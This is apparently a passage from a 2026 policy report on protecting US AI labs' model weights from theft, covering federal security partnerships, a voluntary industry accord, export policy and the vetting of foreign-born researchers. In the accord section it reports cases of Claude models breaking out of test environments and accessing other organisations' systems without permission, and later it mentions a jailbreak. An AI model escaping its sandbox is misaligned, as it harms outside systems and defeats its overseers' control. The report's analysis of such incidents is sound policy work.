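- **Personnel vetting.** Agencies could help a company check the people it employs.
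- **Joint security research.** This is for work that companies cannot do alone, which might include chips that run a model without exposing its weights to the machine's operator.
- **Data-centre security.** The help covers both physical and cyber security. Labs often rent their computing, so the agencies may have to work with the landlord as well.
- **Technical support like that for defence contractors.** The NSA offers contractors free services such as blocking connections to known malicious sites.

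The offer to give labs the support that contractors receive is generous, because a lab could get it without taking on a contractor's security duties or selling to the government. The Senate's proposed trial of intelligence sharing, by contrast, would exclude labs that don't serve a defence or intelligence agency.

Trump wrote that the partnerships "may include" these kinds of help, so the agencies could comply by offering just one of them. Section 4(c) also replaces Homeland Security and CAISI, which the Action Plan had put in the lead, with agencies that probably have less everyday contact with civilian technology companies. The Energy Department is a sensible addition because its laboratories have guarded nuclear weapons designs for decades. The FBI is missing again, even though Trump addressed the memorandum to its director, among others. Agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies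 only "when practicable", so a lab may still get overlapping visits from four of them.

The memorandum's call for "deep, proactive" partnerships applies to the whole national security establishment, and its stated purpose is to get the newest models to national security staff quickly. Defense One, however, had reported it as an instruction to the FBI and ODNI. Buying a lab's models would bring officials closer to the lab, but would not by itself make the lab harder to steal from.

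Another part of the memorandum could hinder the partnerships. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. An agency can retain such a company for up to a year at a time for certain reasons, including sharing threat intelligence. This exception is wise, because a foreign intelligence service will be just as interested in a lab that has quarrelled with the Pentagon. Still, a lab that has lost its contracts may be less willing to let the NSA look at its network.

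The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. As of early December, no agency appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c). The order did not require an announcement, and labs with foreign customers had reason to avoid one. The joint advisory on distillation is not evidence of a partnership because any developer could read it, although it came out less than a month before the deadline and dealt with the one threat that section 4(c) names.

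Companies were also organising among themselves. Goryachev (2026) wrote in a blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, that Nvidia, Microsoft and 38 other firms had formed an AI security alliance in late July. The alliance could help spread good practice, but members might hesitate to tell 39 other companies about a weakness they had not yet fixed.

### The White House accord

Four days before the deadline for the partnerships, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The two-page document is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of control:

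1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It should also make sure that its models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

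None of these layers, as Mascellino described them, covers foreign spies, theft of model weights or employees who leak secrets. The accord is about harm a model might do. Mascellino linked its wording on hacking to recent incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic, for instance, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

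The two problems overlap somewhat. If a model can get out of a test environment, the barrier around it was weaker than the company believed, and a human intruder might be able to cross it from the outside. Controls that limit outgoing traffic would hinder both a runaway model and a thief. But a company could do well on all four layers while hundreds of its employees could copy the weights.

On 3 December the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee.

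Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, added that the companies must submit plans by the end of the year for handling cybersecurity risks. This probably refers to models that help hackers, since Faisal listed it with biosecurity, but it could also include the security of the labs themselves. He also noted that nobody had set a date for finishing an audit or a penalty for missing a deadline.

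The pending standards are nevertheless a good opportunity to deal with theft, because the companies have not yet settled them and could add a short requirement to limit and record access to the weights. An auditor already examining a lab's controls could check compliance at little extra cost. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is well placed to ask for this requirement because he chairs the task force and his office is one of those that must develop partnerships under section 4(c). However, each company chooses and pays its own auditor, who might be less strict than an accredited assessor.

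### Voluntary help or required standards

Voluntary help works best when a lab wants to protect itself but doesn't know how. Janet Egan of CNAS made this case for the Action Plan's recommendation. She argued that foreign states have more reason to steal models as training becomes more expensive and the American lead grows, and that companies lack the threat intelligence and national security knowledge to respond in proportion. Regulation could not give them that knowledge. She also wanted the help to reach data centre owners and operators, whom NSPM-11 later included.

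A lab can also be more candid with people who can't punish it. An NSA team might find, for example, that a contractor's forgotten account still has access to the weights. A lab that expects only advice has good reason to let the team look, but one that expects a fine might keep the team out or bring in its lawyers first. This candor is useful while officials are still learning how labs work.

Help is much less effective when a lab knows what to do and has decided against it. Strict limits on access to the weights slow researchers down, so a lab that adopts them alone may fall behind rivals that don't. Every lab might prefer that all of them had better security and still be unwilling to go first. A requirement that applied to all of them would remove most of that disadvantage, at least among American companies. Egan herself thought that mandatory requirements "may ultimately be needed" in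 the longer term.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) wanted the government to move faster, arguing in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The administration has taken the opposite approach. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the administration presented the industry accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

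The urgency of the choice depends partly on the length of the American lead. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece written after DeepSeek's success, cited expert estimates that Chinese AI was only seven to ten months behind. If a lab finishes a model four months before releasing it, a spy who steals it on the first day could wipe out about half of that lead, whereas distillers have to wait until the model is on sale. The government therefore has good reason to protect unreleased models first, whether it relies on help or on rules.

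Security standards would be hard to require in practice because the government has not published any that suit a frontier lab. The NSA's guidance under section 6601 does not seem to be public, and the Action Plan's standards for high-security data centres are for secret government work. If Congress required level 5 protection tomorrow, no lab could comply, but a requirement for "reasonable" security would let every lab claim it already complied.

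Officials could get around this by using voluntary help to find out which measures work. If joint exercises at several labs showed that attackers usually reached the weights through researchers' ordinary accounts, for instance, Congress could require better control of those accounts and leave the rest to the companies. But someone outside the partnerships would have to learn the results, and Section 4(c) requires no report, even a secret one, on how many labs accepted help or what it achieved. A spy would gain very little from an annual count, without names, of the labs that accepted each kind of help, and Congress could use it to see whether the voluntary approach was reaching most of the industry.

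The government could also take a middle course and offer its most valuable help, such as classified threat intelligence, only to labs that agree to meet a basic security standard and report serious intrusions. This would resemble its arrangement with defence contractors. However, the labs with the worst security might refuse, and officials would then be unable to warn them. It would be better to give urgent warnings to every lab and attach conditions only to long-term support.

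Government contracts could have a similar effect. NSPM-11 also called for a joint strategy within 120 days to establish "baseline AI security practices" for the national security agencies' own use of AI, and the agencies could require their suppliers to follow the same practices. Crowell & Moring noted that the partnerships and the AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse that Trump had proposed three days earlier are both voluntary, so contract terms would be harder to ignore.

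### Guarding AI while exporting it

The Action Plan also promotes selling American AI abroad, and critics can reasonably ask how this fits with protecting it. The plan calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The day the plan was released, Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program. Two months earlier, his administration had announced the end of the export rule on model weights.

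The plan argues that refusing to sell American AI abroad would be an "unforced error", because other countries would buy from America's rivals and come to depend on them. Chilukuri compared this to the spread of 4G and 5G mobile networks, when Huawei often beat Western companies by offering equipment, finance and support together. Egan thought selling complete systems would give countries less reason to build their own AI from scratch. The official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists exporting AI alongside stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. The plan directs officials to help with deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards".

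This is a fair answer for some exports. A company in Kenya can use an American model over the internet while its weights stay in the United States, and a foreign government that buys American chips doesn't receive any weights with them. The danger is greater when a lab puts a copy of its model in a foreign data centre, perhaps because local law requires customers' data to stay in the country. The lab then has to trust another company's staff and a foreign government to protect the weights. How secure the weights are depends on the security requirements, which the plan doesn't set out, although the abandoned export rule did.

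Supporters of exports have also asked for stronger security. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* argued for promoting American AI in important markets "while enforcing strong security standards". America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* called for new security guarantees in the government's export programmes. The administration could answer much of the objection by making the old rule's protections for weights a condition of government support, without bringing back the rule's limits on chip sales.

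The plan also supports open models. The White House wanted leading American models with published weights, which anyone can download, including a Chinese military laboratory. It argued that open models benefit start-ups and researchers, and that American ones could become the standard worldwide. It left the decision to publish to each developer. This policy is consistent with protecting secret weights, since a company can publish one model and still need help guarding another. But the plan offers no test for when a model is too dangerous to publish, so a lab could lawfully publish weights that the NSA would have tried hard to keep from China.

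## Screening staff without losing foreign talent

An employee can steal a lab's model weights even if they are kept in an American data centre with good defences against hackers. Labs can reduce this risk by screening the people they hire and limiting what they can reach. But many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, and a large share of those come from China, the country American officials worry about most. Screening that drives them away could do the labs more harm than good.

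### How many researchers come from abroad

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). That definition would include US-born researchers with foreign degrees.

A second count used a different method and got a similar result. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) drew on a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. The sample uses the country of a person's first degree as a rough sign of origin. Of those working at American institutions, 31% had taken that degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India.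 This method counts someone who moved from China to the United States as a child and took a first degree there as American. It also doesn't show who has since become a US citizen, which matters a great deal in law.

China's share of the field has probably grown since. Sheehan and Zhuang report that researchers of Chinese origin made up nearly half of the authors sampled at NeurIPS 2022, up from 29% three years earlier. Just Security gives a lower figure, 38%, for NeurIPS 2024 and other conferences. The two figures are hard to reconcile, perhaps because the samples differ.

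None of these figures covers the staff of a frontier lab, because the companies don't publish their employees' nationalities. The best partial evidence is the list of 11 researchers Meta named for its new Superintelligence Lab in June 2025. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). They were star recruits, so the foreign-born share among ordinary engineers could be quite different. But labs would struggle to replace foreign researchers with American graduates, since international students earned nearly 60% of AI-related doctorates at American universities over the past decade, according to the National Security Policy Center (2026).

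### One memorandum with two aims

President Biden used NSM-25 both to attract foreign researchers and to guard against spies. Section 3.1 made it "a national security priority" to help noncitizens highly skilled in AI enter and work in the United States lawfully. The State, Defense and Homeland Security departments had to use all available legal authorities to bring them in quickly, with "all appropriate vetting". Section 3.2 listed insider threats among the ways foreign competitors had obtained American research.

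A country can admit more researchers while guarding its model weights more closely, but the two aims conflicted over visas. Biden's memorandum gave his national security adviser 90 days to bring agencies together on faster visa processing, including narrower criteria for "secure advisory opinions", the extra security checks that consular officers request from Washington. If fewer applicants go through that check, more depends on employers noticing problems later, and the memorandum didn't advise them on how to do that.

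NSPM-11, Trump's replacement for the earlier memorandum, dropped its provisions on admitting noncitizens. Asked at a July 2025 event how the administration planned to recruit the world's best AI talent, Michael Kratsios spoke mostly about electricians and other skilled workers who build data centres, and proposed no visa reforms, Lawfare reported.

Officials and legislators wrote very little about vetting itself. The congressional text of H.R. 3919, the House bill for an AI Security Playbook, mentioned "personnel vetting and security clearance adjudication processes" only as part of a hypothetical government-run project, so the NSA could have complied without advising any private lab on screening. The White House text of NSPM-11 offers "assisting with personnel vetting" to existing companies that are willing to accept it. That is more practical, but it doesn't specify whether agencies would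 check every researcher or only those who work closely with the model weights, what they would look for, or whether someone who failed could find out why.

### What the senators asked

On 29 April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley sent nine questions to each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, and how many people can access its model weights. They also asked how many nationals of the People's Republic of China it employs, how many of those can access the weights, and which roles, if any, it closes to them. The text from Banks's office asks for replies by 26 May, but Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gives 20 May. No company appears to have published its reply.

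The most useful question is how many people in total have access to a lab's weights. If 500 employees can copy them, the lab has a problem regardless of their nationality. The senators would learn much less from a count of Chinese nationals, because it doesn't show whether any of them has done anything suspicious or what stops them from doing so.

The senators also justified their questions by citing Gladstone's 2025 report, which claims that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy. If so, counting Chinese citizens is the wrong measure, because it leaves out Chinese-born Americans with parents in Shanghai. It also leaves out threats from other countries. According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a New York Times investigation found that AI companies faced threats from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors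 as well as China.

The question about closed roles is awkward for a company's lawyers because answering "none" may make the lab look careless to the senators, while listing some roles may amount to admitting illegal discrimination.

### What discrimination law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people worse because of their race or national origin. It can also forbid a neutral rule that disproportionately harms one group, unless the employer shows that the job requires the rule. A separate 1866 law prohibits discrimination based on ancestry, and some courts have applied it to bias against noncitizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from preferring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents in hiring, but gives people on temporary work visas less protection.

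Both modern laws have exceptions for national security. Title VII exempts jobs where a statute or executive order sets a security requirement that the person has not met. The immigration act allows a citizenship requirement if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract demands it. A lab can usually rely on these exceptions when it follows a government order, but not when it bans Chinese nationals on its own initiative.

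Export controls are the most likely source of such an order. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a licence. Chip makers and aerospace firms have worked under this rule for decades. It doesn't apply to permanent residents, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can see the same files as an American.

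### From access limits to exclusion

| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss | Limits in discrimination law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting access by role | Attempts by anyone outside a small group to copy the weights | Theft by the few who need access | Few, if limits follow the job and not the person's origin |
| Monitoring | Unusual copying or queries | Ideas that people carry out in their heads | A lab can't single out staff of one origin |
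| Background checks | False work histories, hidden employers, debts | People whom a foreign service recruits or threatens after they are hired | Questions about foreign ties must suit the job, because they burden immigrants more |
| Government-assisted vetting | Ties that only intelligence agencies know about | People the agencies have never noticed | The lab still answers for its decision |
| Security clearances | Foreign influence, money troubles, false statements | Cleared citizens who later turn | Lawful where the government requires a clearance, risky as a lab's own rule |
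| Exclusion by nationality | Spies with the excluded passport, along with all their innocent compatriots | Spies with any other passport | Probably unlawful unless a government rule requires it |

Limiting access is the easiest first step because it reduces the number of people a lab has to worry about. Just Security's contributors proposed basing the depth of each check on the employee's access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would get closer checks, and the few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would get the closest checks.

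Monitoring can catch someone who passed every earlier check. Linwei Ding copied files for about a year, so an alarm on unusual uploads might have stopped him early. At an AI lab, recording who opens which file is not enough, because an employee can ask a powerful internal model to produce sensitive information that no file contains. Just Security therefore recommended logging employees' prompts and the models' answers. Labs are hiring for this kind of work. Anthropic hired 33 counterintelligence employees in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

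The main legal obstacle to background checks in California is a privacy law. A lab that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organisation works against economic espionage, objected in his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) that nobody should share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. His concern about sources and methods is reasonable, but a copy also lets candidates correct mistakes, which are likely when thousands of people in China share the same name in Latin letters.

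Government help could get around this obstacle, because an agency could keep the sensitive details and send the lab only a recommendation. Just Security also suggested that Congress override the California procedures for a few defined roles. But a secret recommendation is hard to challenge. If an agency confuses a researcher with someone else, she may lose a job without learning that a government file was the reason, and she could still sue the lab. A right of appeal to an official who can see the file would reduce the danger.

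Security clearances involve the most thorough investigation, but generally only citizens can hold one, and a company can't request one without a government sponsor. Requiring clearances for work on commercial models would shut out most of the foreign researchers whom section 3.1 of NSM-25 aimed to attract. Labs could instead borrow the criteria in the government's guidelines for clearance decisions, which cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Nothing in those criteria prevents a lab from applying them to noncitizens.

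On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals, including its own employees inside the United States, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. It had been concerned about a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The order showed how quickly the government can cut foreign staff off from their work, but because it was a response to a jailbreak, it did not test whether excluding them prevents spying.

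In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration what its legal basis was and how foreign employees who pose no security risk would keep their access. Just Security, citing The Information, reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff from frontier models across the industry but backed off after companies objected.

Critics of exclusion think it would help China. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, called it "strategic self-harm" that would push talent elsewhere and speed up China's own research. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argued that researchers denied government grants over their affiliations still have their ideas and gain a reason to look for money abroad. The argument is stronger for staff dismissed by a frontier lab, because they also know how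 the lab trains its models.

### What the China Initiative cost

The best evidence on the harm suspicion can do comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The department never published a full list of cases, so MIT Technology Review compiled its own in December 2021. It listed 77 cases against about 150 people, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases involved a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or jobs.

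About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Some cases were still pending and some defendants were in China, out of reach, so this figure doesn't show how many were innocent. But the cases against academics went badly for prosecutors. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT four months later. When Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the China Initiative, he said he had found no bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

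Prosecutors won their best-known academic case, against the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber. He had hidden a contract with China's Thousand Talents Program that promised up to $50,000 a month, according to *Safeguarding Academia*, a 2025 bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center. A jury convicted him of lying to the authorities, not of theft, and in April 2025 he took a full-time post at a Chinese university. Because Lieber is American, a ban on Chinese nationals would not have affected him, but a routine question about outside employment, with a penalty for lying, might have.

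In 2021 the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100 surveyed 1,949 scientists at American universities. Among those of Chinese descent, 42% felt racially profiled by the US government (a result Sheehan and Zhuang also cite), compared with about 9% of the others. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 university scientists of Chinese descent, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, in which 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to reply to either survey, but this is unlikely to fully explain the large gap between the groups in the first.

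Fewer AI researchers left than those answers might suggest. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had undergraduate degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. Chinese doctoral graduates have long stayed at a similar rate. The sample is small, however, and covers researchers who were already established. Scientists in other fields left in greater numbers.

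The loss may be larger among people who never came. Sheehan and Zhuang found signs that more of China's best AI researchers now stay at home, but China's AI industry has also become much more attractive, and the pandemic cut travel. Nobody has separated the effect of the prosecutions from these causes. Even one departure can matter. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, which American agencies now accuse of distilling American models. Sheehan and Zhuang give no evidence that suspicion drove him away.

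### Whether China can compel its people abroad

Security officials reply that even a loyal researcher may not be free to refuse China's intelligence services. David Vigneault made this point in 2023 when he claimed that Chinese law binds every person of Chinese origin, which went further than the law's text. But in the same answer, according to the Hoover Institution transcript, he said universities should keep attracting talent from around the world, "including from China". In its 2025 bulletin, NCSC distinguished between China's government and Chinese Americans, as Wray had done at the summit.

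Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

In their campaign against the China Initiative, civil rights groups had answered the argument about compulsion before Vigneault made it. They held that the government should investigate people for what they do, not for where their families come from. Even if Chinese law lets Beijing demand help, that doesn't show that a particular engineer in San Francisco has received such a demand or agreed to it.

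The groups are right about how to treat individuals, though threats against relatives can work on an honest person, as the officials say. The danger of coercion is also a reason not to penalise people for having family in China. A researcher who expects to lose her job will probably hide that the security services have visited her parents. A lab is more likely to hear about the threat in time if it promises that she will keep her job, perhaps with a temporary move away from the model weights.

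Some employees will give in to foreign pressure without telling anyone, so a lab can't rely on disclosure alone for the few who can copy the model weights. It could require a second person to approve every copy, no matter who requests it. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit or intimidate two employees instead of one, and the lab would not have to guess which employees had relatives in China.
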